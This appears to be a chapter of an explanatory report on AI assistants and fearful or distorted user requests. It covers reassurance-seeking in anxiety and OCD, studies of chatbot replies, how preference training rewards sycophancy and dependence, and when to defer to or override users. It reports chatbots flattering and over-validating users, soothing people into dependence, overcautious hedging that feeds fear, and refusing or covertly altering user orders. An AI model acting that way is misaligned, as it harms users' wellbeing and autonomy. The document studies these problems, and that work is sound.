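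Agents also differ in how they handle such a conflict. When the models had both sources and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Ben could get a different journey from each model without knowing why.

### Detecting distorted thinking in a message

An assistant often has only a person's message, with no record of their past choices. In 2021, Sagarika Shreevastava and Peter Foltz trained programs to detect cognitive distortions in text, using people's questions to therapists that annotators had marked for distorted thinking. The best program had an F1 score of 0.79 for telling distorted passages from others. This score combines the share of flagged passages that were distorted with the share of distorted passages that the program flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The programs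 did much worse at identifying the type of distortion.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, but a better model still needs correct answers to be measured against. The annotators agreed on whether a passage was distorted only about 60 per cent of the time, and on the type of distortion about a third of the time. A model that matched one annotator perfectly would therefore often contradict another. In 2024, Sehee Lim and colleagues tested a large language model on the same material and found that it often reported distortions where the annotators had marked none. They reduced these false positives by having several copies of the model debate each case.

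False positives matter more when distortion is uncommon. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 orders to sell shares are distorted, and that a detector catches 80 of them but also flags a fifth of the 900 sound ones. It will flag 260 orders, of which 180 are sound. If an agent refused every flagged order, about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. An agent that asked the user about each flagged order would do less harm.

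These error rates also concern the wording of a passage, but an assistant needs to know whether the distortion explains the request. Ben might write in a panic but want to drive because of the scenery. Chen might send a single calm line, "Sell everything", after a night of terror. The wording also can't show whether a fear fits the facts. "He is going to find me, I know he is, I have to get out" looks like catastrophizing, but it could be an accurate report if Dina wrote it.

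## Reassurance on request and how it can sustain anxiety

Ana has asked about her mole on thirty nights, and each time the assistant has correctly told her that her doctor found it harmless. The answers gave her the information she asked for, but if she is asking because she wants to stop worrying, they haven't worked and may be part of the reason she still asks.

*Reassurance-seeking* means repeatedly asking for confirmation that a fear is unfounded, in order to relieve anxiety. Much of the research on it concerns *obsessive-compulsive disorder* (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts cause distress and people repeat acts called compulsions to relieve it. Ana has not been diagnosed with OCD. People with other kinds of anxiety also seek reassurance, but findings about OCD apply to her only if her asking works the same way.

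### How one answer leads to the next question

Wang (2026), in *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction*, describes a cycle that might run like this for Ana:

1. In bed, she notices the mole and wonders whether the doctor missed something.
2. She asks the assistant whether it is cancer.
3. The assistant repeats the doctor's finding, and her dread subsides.
4. By the next evening the relief has worn off. The doctor could still have been wrong, and that small doubt feels dangerous.
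5. She asks again, because asking helped last night.

The doubt returns because Ana's difficulty is what psychologists call *intolerance of uncertainty*, not a lack of information. She finds "probably fine" unbearable, and no honest answer can give her certainty.

Asking also interferes with learning, as the button did in Lovibond's experiment. Ana can credit the assistant's answer for every night that passes without disaster, so she doesn't find out that she already knew enough to put the question aside. Wang adds that reassurance tends to lose its effect, so people need more of it to get the same relief.

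A 2023 study by Allison Meyer and colleagues found that people's anxiety and reassurance-seeking rose and fell together from day to day. This fits the idea that seeking reassurance sustains anxiety, but it would also happen if anxiety made people seek reassurance and seeking it did no harm.

### Why therapists limit reassurance

The best-supported psychological treatment for OCD is *exposure and response prevention*, in which patients deliberately face what they fear and resist the compulsion that would relieve the fear. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain the current theory of how it works. Patients predict that something bad will happen, tolerate the uncertainty long enough to see that it doesn't, and so learn something new that competes with the old fear but doesn't erase it. Reassurance can end the uncertainty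 before they learn this.

Exposure could test a prediction of Ana's such as "if I don't ask, I'll be awake until morning". If she leaves her phone in the kitchen and is asleep by one, she has learned that she can fall asleep without asking, which she couldn't have learned from a thirty-first answer. Exposure couldn't quickly prove to her that the mole is harmless, since a cancer might take months to become noticeable.

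Therapists involve families for the same reason. Zaboski and colleagues report that when relatives answer patients' repeated questions, symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. Worse symptoms may also be partly the cause, since relatives probably give more reassurance to people who are more ill.

The evidence for the treatment as a whole is stronger. Zaboski and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found large effects. The American hospital group Mass General Brigham reports in an announcement, *App offers treatment for obsessive compulsive disorder*, that cognitive behaviour therapy reduces symptoms in around 60 to 80 per cent of patients. The group's researchers ran a randomised trial of a smartphone version. Patients who used the app did better than the comparison group and were less likely to drop out (5 per cent compared with 23 per cent). Sabine Wilhelm, one of the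 researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that exposure and response prevention was the most likely reason. But the app also taught patients to step back from their thoughts, so the trial can't show how much they gained from giving up their rituals.

Nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens this kind of learning, as Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge. They argue by analogy that a chatbot that always answers works like a relative who always answers. They also don't think patients do best when nobody answers. Therapists have to judge how much discomfort and delay a patient can benefit from.

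### A listener who never tires

Ashleigh Golden and the psychiatrist Elias Aboujaoude applied this reasoning to chatbots in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. In their model, general-purpose chatbots can help sustain OCD and anxiety disorders by reinforcing intolerance of uncertainty, avoidance, reassurance-seeking and a compulsive need to know.

In *Is AI Triggering Anxiety and OCD?*, Aboujaoude told his interviewer, Hepburn, about someone who keeps asking their partner whether the stove is off. After three or four times, the partner stops answering and the questioner feels embarrassed. With a chatbot, neither refusal nor embarrassment stops the questions. He also described a perfectionist patient who used to spend three or four hours planning a business trip and, since discovering chatbots, spends ten to twelve. These are a clinician's observations, and people whose chatbot habits do them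 no harm have less reason to visit his clinic.

In *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) examined 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31 of them, people described compulsions that involved AI. They asked it for reassurance, confessed to it or had it make decisions for them. One person had started sending their worries to ChatGPT instead of to their friends, and joked that the friends probably thought they were getting better.

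In a more positive post, one person said that asking AI for reassurance always got them out of a spiral, though a single post can't show whether this was a lasting benefit or just relief before the next doubt. Another person reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions. Barkhuff coded the posts alone and chose them by keyword and relevance, so 31 in 100 is not an estimate of how many people with OCD use AI this way.

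Sarah Armstrong (2026), in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, describes a single patient in more detail. "Hailey" is in her mid-twenties and has generalised anxiety disorder and depression, not OCD. She began using ChatGPT in 2024, when her boss recommended it for emails to customers. Over the next two years she came to use it for about 90 per cent of her professional emails, to interpret messages from men she was dating, and to predict whether graduate schools would accept her. The predictions made her more distressed, but she found it hard to stop asking for them.

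Hailey knew that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so she told ChatGPT to be blunt. Then she asked it, "Are you just saying that?" She had wanted answers she could trust, but asking for bluntness gave her something else to check. She had once written essays easily, but now she stared at the screen. In therapy, she concluded that she had lost confidence more than ability. Her history can't show that ChatGPT caused this, because she used it most during a breakup and while applying to graduate schools, both of which could have made her more anxious anyway.

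Evidence from patient interviews is more mixed. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2024 interviews with 24 adults who said they had OCD. The interviews were mostly about AI in medical care, not participants' own chatbot habits. Many participants valued reassurance from a human clinician, although Mokhtar and colleagues note that OCD itself may have shaped this view. One participant thought AI could write good scripts for exposure exercises.

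*Examining the Roles of Technology Across the Health Care Journey*, by Gupta, Occhino-Moede and colleagues, draws on the same interviews. It reports that one participant relied heavily on an AI tool for mental health support after feeling dismissed by a clinician. Had the tool refused every anxious question, it might have seemed just as dismissive.

Surveys don't settle whether chatbots make people more anxious. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (2026) found that students who depended more on chatbots were also more anxious, but it measured both at the same time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental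 health. This is evidence against the idea that heavy use generally makes young people more anxious. It is weaker evidence about Ana, because people can depend on AI for many things besides reassurance.

### How chatbots reply

For a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Wang tested how chatbots reply to people who want reassurance. Wang turned 360 reassurance-seeking Reddit posts into prompts and gave each one to four models. GPT-5.4, one of the four, then judged which of eight behaviours each reply showed. The table lists five of these behaviours and the percentage of replies that showed each.

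| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen-3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave excessive certainty | 82 | 68 | 98 | 96 |
| Told the user what to conclude or do | 78 | 61 | 99 | 93 |
| Kept the user engaged in further analysis | 91 | 69 | 3 | 1 |
| Acknowledged uncertainty or its own limits | 53 | 38 | 17 | 24 |
| Named the reassurance-seeking pattern | 20 | 38 | 19 | 23 |

Qwen and Gemma mostly gave a definite answer and ended there. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave less definite answers but often offered to keep discussing the question, which may be no better for someone who can't stop returning to it.

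In one example, a 21-year-old who was terrified of the fatal nerve disease ALS wanted reassurance that thinking about ALS couldn't cause it. GPT-5.4 replied that it couldn't, suggested seeing a doctor once, and correctly explained that reassurance helps for a moment, but a person with health anxiety soon wants more. It then invited the user to seek more reassurance by offering to go through their symptoms to see whether they fitted anxiety better than ALS.

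The judge marked the start of this reply as excessively certain. But thinking about ALS doesn't cause it, and it is hard to see why a chatbot should express doubt about that. The figures of 68 to 98 per cent therefore probably include some answers that were simply true.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-5.4 graded its own replies along with the other models'. Three people checked its judgment of which posts sought reassurance, but not its scoring of the replies. Each model replied only once to each prompt, so the test can't show what happens when someone comes back the next night. Newer models have since come out.

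Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested longer exchanges. A language model played users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, including OCD, and one of six aims, including getting reassurance. It held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and other models scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was. Scores rose as conversations went on, but were lowest for simulated users with OCD and those who mainly wanted reassurance.

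Wang's test and this one measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared OCD with conditions such as psychosis and mania, in which a chatbot might endorse a delusion or help with a reckless plan. A soothing, correct answer about a mole looks harmless by comparison. A single ten-turn conversation also can't show the effect of thirty nights of reassurance. The study simulated both the users and their distress, and its chatbots, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were older than those Wang tested.

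The experiment did suggest that a chatbot's early replies affect its later ones. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, its later replies were also less concerning. The difference was still detectable five turns later, although it was only about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

### When caution feeds the fear

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* that overcautious health answers also harm anxious people, so a developer who responded to Wang's figures by making an assistant hedge more could still do harm. If the assistant told Ana that it couldn't rule out cancer, listed warning signs to look for every day and urged her to see another doctor, she would have more to check and a new reason to think something was wrong. Guo and colleagues warn that answers like this can lead people to have unnecessary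 tests or avoid safe foods. They suspect some of the caution is meant to protect companies from liability.

There is some evidence that the same information affects people differently. Doherty-Torstrick and colleagues found in 2016 that people with severe health anxiety felt more anxious after checking their symptoms online, while people with little health anxiety felt relieved. In 2025, Wong and colleagues asked two AI search tools about the complications of medical procedures. The tools mentioned in at most 5 per cent of their answers that the complications were rare. An accurate answer about what might go wrong can still frighten people if it leaves out how rarely it happens.

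In a small test in August 2025, Guo and colleagues put 21 questions to three chatbots, drawing on the worries of two team members with current or past OCD. One question concerned chest pain that doctors had judged benign more than twenty times. One team member labelled the replies, and a second person checked ten of them. The two agreed moderately well overall, but no better than chance on whether a reply encouraged "what if" thinking, which is central to their argument. The test gives examples of overcaution but doesn't measure how common it is.

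Wang's list gives credit for "I can't diagnose you", but the same sentence could do badly on the list from Guo and colleagues, who want a chatbot to say clearly when a risk is low. An assistant can satisfy both by being as certain as the evidence allows and saying what the evidence is. For example, "Your doctor examined it and found it harmless" is firm without implying that doctors are never wrong.

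### The first question and the twentieth

Suppose Ana asks about the mole for the first time on the day after her appointment. She may have missed half of what the doctor said. The assistant should tell her plainly that the doctor found the mole harmless, that an examination is much better evidence than a description, and that she should go back if the mole changes or bleeds. This last piece of advice gives her a reason to act but doesn't require her to inspect the mole every evening. The assistant has no reason to bring up anxiety, since many people would be satisfied with this answer.

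By the twentieth night, she has heard that answer nineteen times. The assistant should first ask whether anything has changed, because a mole that has started to bleed would raise a new question. If nothing has changed, it might write: "Then I have nothing to add to what your doctor told you. I know it feels urgent again tonight. You've asked me this most evenings, and the relief hasn't lasted." It could remind her that she said she'd like to stop asking, and suggest something to do for the next half-hour. It shouldn't end by offering to go through her symptoms.

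The AI also shouldn't explain the cycle and then add "but no, it isn't cancer", because Ana would probably only take in the last part. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) found a similar contradiction in how chatbots replied to a distressed user who wanted a luxury item to look impressive. GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 usually told the user that a designer bag wouldn't solve the problem and then helped them choose something to buy. Claude 4.6 gave no shopping advice and averaged four questions per turn, which could feel like an interrogation. Lee recommends a supportive reply with one short cue toward another way of seeing the problem. The study examined the chatbots' replies but didn't measure whether users felt better.

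An assistant often can't tell how many times someone has asked a question, because a new conversation may not include any record of earlier ones, but the wording can help. Wang found reassurance-seeking posts partly by searching for phrases such as "my doctor said but" and "I know it is probably fine but". People who write this way have already had an answer and found that it wasn't enough, so they may have asked for reassurance many times before their first message to the assistant. However, someone may also ask the same question five times just because the replies were confusing.

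Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at whether a person stops when a task is finished or, as in reassurance seeking, when the answer feels right. The assistant could ask Ana what she would need to hear to settle her question. If she says she would need to know whether to go back to the doctor, it can tell her. If she can't think of anything, another answer is unlikely to help for long.

Zaboski and colleagues propose that patients who rely on chatbots for reassurance cut down in stages. A patient might start by asking only once, without follow-up questions or rewording to get a more certain answer, and later make small decisions without asking at all. Patients can also instruct a chatbot to refuse them reassurance, but they can get round this by opening a new session, and checking that the instruction still works could become another compulsion. Nobody has tested these proposals yet.

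They all depend on the patient agreeing to a plan, usually with a therapist who reviews each step. Ana's assistant could help her find a therapist or, on a calm afternoon, work out a first step with her. If it answered her for thirty nights and then refused on the thirty-first, she might turn to a search engine instead.

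## What preference training learns from fearful and biased judgments

Suppose Ana's assistant declines to tell her again that the mole is harmless and instead suggests something to do for the next half-hour. She may well give that reply a thumbs-down, and the next night give a thumbs-up to one that tells her she is fine. If the developer trains on her ratings, later versions will reassure Ana and everyone else more and question them less. A paid rater who has never met her could have the same effect by picking whichever reply looks kinder.

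### From votes to scores

Developers commonly use the *Bradley-Terry model* to turn such choices into the scores of a reward model. It gives each reply a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of people preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If the rewards are equal, the chance of preferring a is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the reward gap in a's favour grows. Conversely, if a share p of people prefer a, the formula implies a reward gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

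Suppose a developer shows anxious users two replies, one that reassures them and one that asks whether another answer would help. At the time, 80 per cent prefer the reassuring reply, but only 35 per cent do when the developer asks again a week later.

| Ratings | Share preferring reassurance | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| In the moment | 80% | 1.39 |
| A week later | 35% | −0.62 |
| Pooled, three quarters of them immediate | 68.75% | 0.79 |

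Training on the pooled ratings still favours reassurance. It would favour the later view only if later ratings made up more than two thirds of the data, and they are usually much scarcer, because a thumbs-up takes a second while a follow-up requires finding the person again. Training can also exaggerate a majority. Because it pushes the assistant towards whichever reply scores higher, the assistant may end up reassuring nearly everyone, even though almost a third of the ratings favoured the other reply.

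Ana's later rating isn't necessarily better. By then she may have forgotten how bad she felt at midnight, and an hour of relief has some value even if it doesn't last. But the pooled score depends on how many ratings of each kind the developer happened to collect, not on how much her relief matters compared with her later view.

### What the record leaves out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's judgments but that the reward model doesn't receive. In the paper's example, a company asks students to rate a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the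 money. Hidden context can also be the day of the week or a lapse in someone's reasoning. Someone who judges differently at midnight than at breakfast is in effect two raters, and the reward model can't tell which one gave a rating.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry method then ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data in which people compare every pair of replies equally often.

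This can give odd results. Suppose people also compare the two replies with a third, a curt refusal. Sixty per cent prefer reassurance to the question, 70 per cent prefer reassurance to the refusal, and 95 per cent prefer the question to the refusal. Reassurance wins 65 per cent of its comparisons on average, and the question wins 67.5 per cent (the average of 40 and 95). Training would therefore score the question higher, even though most people prefer reassurance to it. Without the refusal, reassurance would score higher. Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. People who want reassurance could help it win by claiming to prefer the refusal to the question.

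Votes also don't record how much each user gains or loses. If reassurance leaves 70 users out of 100 one point better off and the other 30 ten points worse off, it does harm on average but wins the vote 70 to 30. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer could recover the average benefit by asking for numerical scores instead and fitting the reward model to their average. That works only if the scores measure benefit, and at midnight Ana might give ten out of ten to anything that stopped the dread.

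### What users approve of

The obvious test of the invented example would be to have frightened people compare two replies, then repeat the comparison once they were calm. The main studies so far are instead about what users approve of in general.

For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgments, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

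The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over the previous year or so. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms. When a conversation showed signs that the harm had happened, the ratings depended on the type of harm. Users who had apparently taken on a false belief were still more positive than average. Those who had acted against their values were much less positive, often because they already regretted it. Developers can therefore use ratings to find mistakes that users have noticed, but training on those ratings may reinforce mistakes that users haven't noticed.

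These figures don't isolate fear. Anxiety was one of many things that could count as vulnerability, and the researchers didn't compare anxious users' ratings with other users' ratings. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, so we can't tell how the same person would have rated a different reply.

Risky conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations over the year. One possible reason is that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people leave feedback about them, so more of the remaining feedback comes from vulnerable users. If so, developers who train models on ratings may increasingly be using feedback from people in distress.

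But skewed ratings don't necessarily produce an equally skewed assistant. The researchers used Claude to write 360 prompts that invited it to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and had one of Anthropic's reward models pick the best. Having more replies to choose from made little difference to how often the reward model picked one that accepted the invitation, so it didn't correct the problem or amplify it as the raw ratings might suggest.

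Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Eleven models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends. Across the three experiments, which had 2,405 participants, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. Changing the tone from warm to neutral didn't alter the effect on their judgment, so making an assistant sound less friendly probably wouldn't help.

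Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore come from dislike of being criticised. Their participants also wanted to hear that they were right, whereas Ana wants to hear that she is safe. Both kinds of reassurance bring quick comfort, but a frightened person usually lacks the confidence that someone in a quarrel may already have.

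*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which followed users for three weeks. By the end of that study, people with a sycophantic assistant were almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their offline social lives. Given a choice of styles, most people chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. Ana might reward a soothing reply for a similar reason, although this research wasn't about fear either.

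If developers train a system on whether people follow its advice, instead of on their ratings, they may reward advice that doesn't help. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those with personal problems said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. Even among people who called their problem very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed it. Yet those who discussed personal problems ended up with no better well-being than the hobby group. A system trained on whether people took its advice would have counted most of these conversations as successes. Each person had only one conversation, so the study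 can't show the effects of talking to an AI every night.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it flattered users too much. Tahseen cites this in *When AI Colludes* as a case in which changes to training and feedback introduced sycophancy that the underlying model didn't have. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. It also said the model had validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, which seems closer to Ana's and Chen's cases than flattery does. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

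### When the assistant changes the person who rates it

Thirty nights of answers may change what Ana likes in an answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of training to cover such changes. In its model, a person's scores depend on a *cognitive state*, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI's actions can change θ. The developer then has to decide which state's scores the AI should maximise.

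In an invented version of Ana's case, the assistant can either *settle* the matter each night by repeating the doctor's finding and saying goodnight, or *soothe* her and invite her to come back. If it soothes her, she is dependent on it the next night. Otherwise, she is steady.

| What the assistant does | Score from steady Ana | Score from dependent Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | 3 | 1 |
| Soothe | 1 | 5 |

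Suppose the developer adds up the scores Ana gives at the time, starting when she is steady. Settling every night for thirty nights earns 90 points. Soothing earns 1 point on the first night and 5 on each of the others, for a total of 146. Soothing has the higher total over any period of three nights or more. Training favours the response with the higher total, so the assistant can make Ana dependent without planning to.

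The developer could instead score every night by what Ana wanted at the start. If she was steady then, settling wins 90 to 30. If she was already dependent, soothing wins 150 to 30, and the assistant keeps soothing her even after she would have changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Their example is a therapy chatbot whose user initially approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, although he might have come to question them later.

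Scoring each night separately removes the incentive to make Ana dependent when she is steady, but it still rewards soothing her once she is dependent. Much preference training scores single replies, so it gives an assistant less incentive to create a habit than scoring the thirty-night total does. That incentive returns if a company keeps whichever version of its assistant brings people back most often.

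A developer can't solve this by forbidding all influence. Ben might rate the first session of a course for nervous fliers badly and the later ones well, and the course would change what he wants just as soothing changes what Ana wants. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe welcome and unwelcome influence. They compare eight ways of choosing which scores to maximise and find that each either allows harmful influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. One of the eight rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, much as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion gives both calm Ben and frightened Ben a veto.

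People's opinions of an assistant also change just from using it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. In a pilot, the chatbot made some conversations more emotionally intense, and the researchers had to add instructions against this.

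### Asking again later

Many of these problems come from asking people at a bad moment, so asking again later can help, but only if they have recovered by then. If a month of soothing has made Ana dependent on it, her rating at the end of the month will also favour it.

Later ratings are also noisier because they reflect intervening events, such as the price changes that affect Chen's regret. The people who reply may also be unrepresentative. Suppose an assistant reassured 100 people, and 60 are glad it did while 40 are sorry. If 10% of the glad people and 30% of the sorry people answer the follow-up, the developer hears from 6 glad people and 12 sorry ones, and concludes that two thirds regret the reassurance. Collecting more replies in the same way wouldn't fix this, because sorry people would still be more likely to answer.

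In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a reply, so that they don't have to wait for the real one. This suits questions such as whether a product has the feature a customer wanted. For Ana, the simulation would have to predict the effect of thirty nights of reassurance, which researchers don't yet know.

Following up with users also raises privacy problems. To ask Ana next week whether the answer helped, a company has to keep a record that she worries about cancer. For Dina, a message asking how the move went could be dangerous if her former partner can see her phone. *Position* accepts that follow-up is difficult and recommends collecting as little as possible, only from people who agree to it. It adds that companies already train on stand-ins such as how long people keep using a product, which also affect users' lives and which nobody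 audits. This is a fair reply in Ana's case, because she could agree to one question a week later. Dina's conversations are better left out of the data altogether, even though it will then include fewer people whose fear was justified.

### Recording the rater's state of mind

A developer who knew which ratings came from frightened people could keep the two gaps in the first example (1.39 and −0.62) separate instead of pooling them. But it is hard to find out who was frightened and whether fear distorted their judgment.

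Tahseen, a psychiatrist, would draw on clinical practice, where clinicians test a patient's account against what they observe, what relatives say and how the illness usually develops. Clinicians who accept an unreliable account without checking it *collude* with the patient, even if the patient is sincere. Tahseen thinks developers risk something similar when they train on judgments whose reliability nobody has assessed. Tahseen proposes that developers and clinicians write rules for labelling preference data, specifying when labellers should prefer a reply that challenges an apparently distorted account to one that affirms it. Developers would publish how well the labellers agreed and compare the assistant's behaviour before and after training.

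Tahseen presents this as a first proposal that still needs testing. He or she concentrates on conditions such as psychosis and mania, but also mentions people whose anxiety drives them to seek medical help. Ordinary fear may be harder to label. Shreevastava and Foltz's annotators often disagreed about which passages were distorted, and they had no relatives to consult. If labellers marked "He is going to find me" as distorted, the assistant would learn to argue with people in danger.

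Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no labels. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some raters had looked for helpful replies and others for harmless ones, without labelling which standard each rater had used. The model identified the replies on which the two standards conflicted. When they also penalised those replies, the model was much less likely to favour answers to prompts designed to get round safety rules.

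If scores for the reassuring reply varied widely, the assistant could ask Ana what she wants before giving it. But the method can find only disagreement that is in the data, and there may be none if everyone rates at midnight. The developer also can't use it to decide whether to believe the frightened raters or the calm ones, since behaviour alone doesn't separate a bias from a value. And if the developer penalised every disputed reply, the assistant might stop warning Ben about driving through the night, because some people hate hearing such warnings.

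Developers can also change the instructions instead of the data. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team made a model more critical just by telling it to start its output with "wait a minute". This takes very little effort, but it would apply to Dina as well as Ana, and a more critical answer about a mole might only give Ana more to doubt.

### Training for how things turn out

*Position* proposes that developers offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Immediate preferences would still guide work such as coding and summarising. In one example, someone keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the person from looking honestly at the situation, but ratings of individual replies would never reflect that effect. The paper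 describes three kinds of training signal, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Signal | What it would mean for Ana | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a single reply | Does the reply help her live with some doubt, and does it keep sympathy separate from agreement? | Researchers have to show that these features predict how people fare |
| A predicted outcome | A second model predicts from the conversation so far how it will turn out | Someone has to define a good outcome first |
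| A comparison of whole conversations | Training favours the conversation that led to less regret or more clarity | Developers have to collect results over weeks |

If Ana sleeps better in a month, it is hard to know which of a hundred replies helped. With the second signal, a developer can reward each reply for how much it changes the predicted outcome. Suppose one reply raises her predicted chance of sleeping well from 30 to 40 per cent and the next lowers it to 35. The first earns 10 points and the second loses 5. The total depends only on where the prediction starts and ends, so the assistant can't collect points by repeatedly upsetting Ana and calming her down. But if the model predicts the wrong thing, such as how pleased she will be with the assistant, this method trains the assistant more efficiently towards the wrong goal.

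Under the proposal, the assistant could also watch for repeated reassurance-seeking during a conversation, slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help. Some developers might prefer to add only this and leave training unchanged, since it is quicker. *Position* replies that training a model for approval would continue to undermine such additions. The OpenAI episode suggests that this effect can be strong, but nobody has yet shown that the proposed training would work better.

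### Whose idea of well-being

Every signal in the table requires someone to decide what counts as doing well. Learning to live with doubt is probably good for Ana, but Dina needs to settle hers quickly and leave. Edith might score poorly on a test of tolerance for uncertainty and still not want an assistant that spends years making her more relaxed. If the developer uses a standard questionnaire about life satisfaction, her spare keys and her children's phone calls count only as far as they affect her answers.

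*Who's in Charge?* shares part of this worry, although its findings help to motivate the proposal. The paper holds that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its judgment for the user's can disempower them however good its intentions. It also allows that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. In that case, a developer who trained the assistant to resist would be overriding something people value rather than correcting a bias.

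*Position* answers the charge of paternalism mainly by proposing that users choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would justify any challenge by citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change the role. The paper concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people.

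Ana would probably choose the coach on a Sunday and switch to the concierge at midnight, so she would need a release condition like those patients write into self-binding directives. People who never open the settings would get the default, which would still learn from their midnight ratings. The default also relies on an idea of well-being, because it treats whatever people like at the time as good for them. *Position* proposes that developers publish what each mode aims at and how they test it, so that Edith could read about the coach and decide to leave the coach off.

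## When to honour, question or override a request

Edith can leave the coach off, but her assistant still has to respond to whatever she asks. There are good arguments for simply doing what she asks and against doing so automatically, and both start from mostly true premises.

### The argument for deferring

1. People usually know better than an assistant what is good for them.
2. Overriding someone's choice about their own life is disrespectful, even if it helps them.
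3. An assistant often can't tell a distorted preference from an unusual value.
4. An assistant that gets this wrong repeats the mistake with millions of people.

So an assistant should do what its users ask.

Ben knows how bad his last flight was and how much he would mind missing his sister's birthday. The assistant probably knows the accident rates better than he does. His choice depends on both, so the first premise is a reason to let him weigh them himself, but not a reason to leave him with a false accident rate.

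The second premise also has limits. It is much more disrespectful for Chen's agent to secretly sell only a tenth of the shares than to refuse his order openly, because after an open refusal he can still argue with it or sell the shares some other way. The premise is weakest when the person has missed a plain fact. Even Mill would briefly stop a man to warn him that the bridge he was about to cross was unsafe, and soft paternalists build on that exception.

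The third premise is well supported by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and by the annotators' disagreement about which messages were distorted. But an assistant that can't recognise distortion also can't be sure that a request is sound. This uncertainty justifies deference only if wrongly overriding people is worse than wrongly obeying them. That is clearly true for Dina, but for Chen it depends on when he needs the money.

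The fourth premise counts against any mistake that many copies of an assistant make together, whether by refusing or by obeying. Suppose ten million people order their agents to sell everything during a crash. If the agents wrongly refused one order in a hundred, 100,000 people would be stuck in a falling market. But if the agents carried out every order within seconds, the sales could push prices down further and frighten more people into selling.

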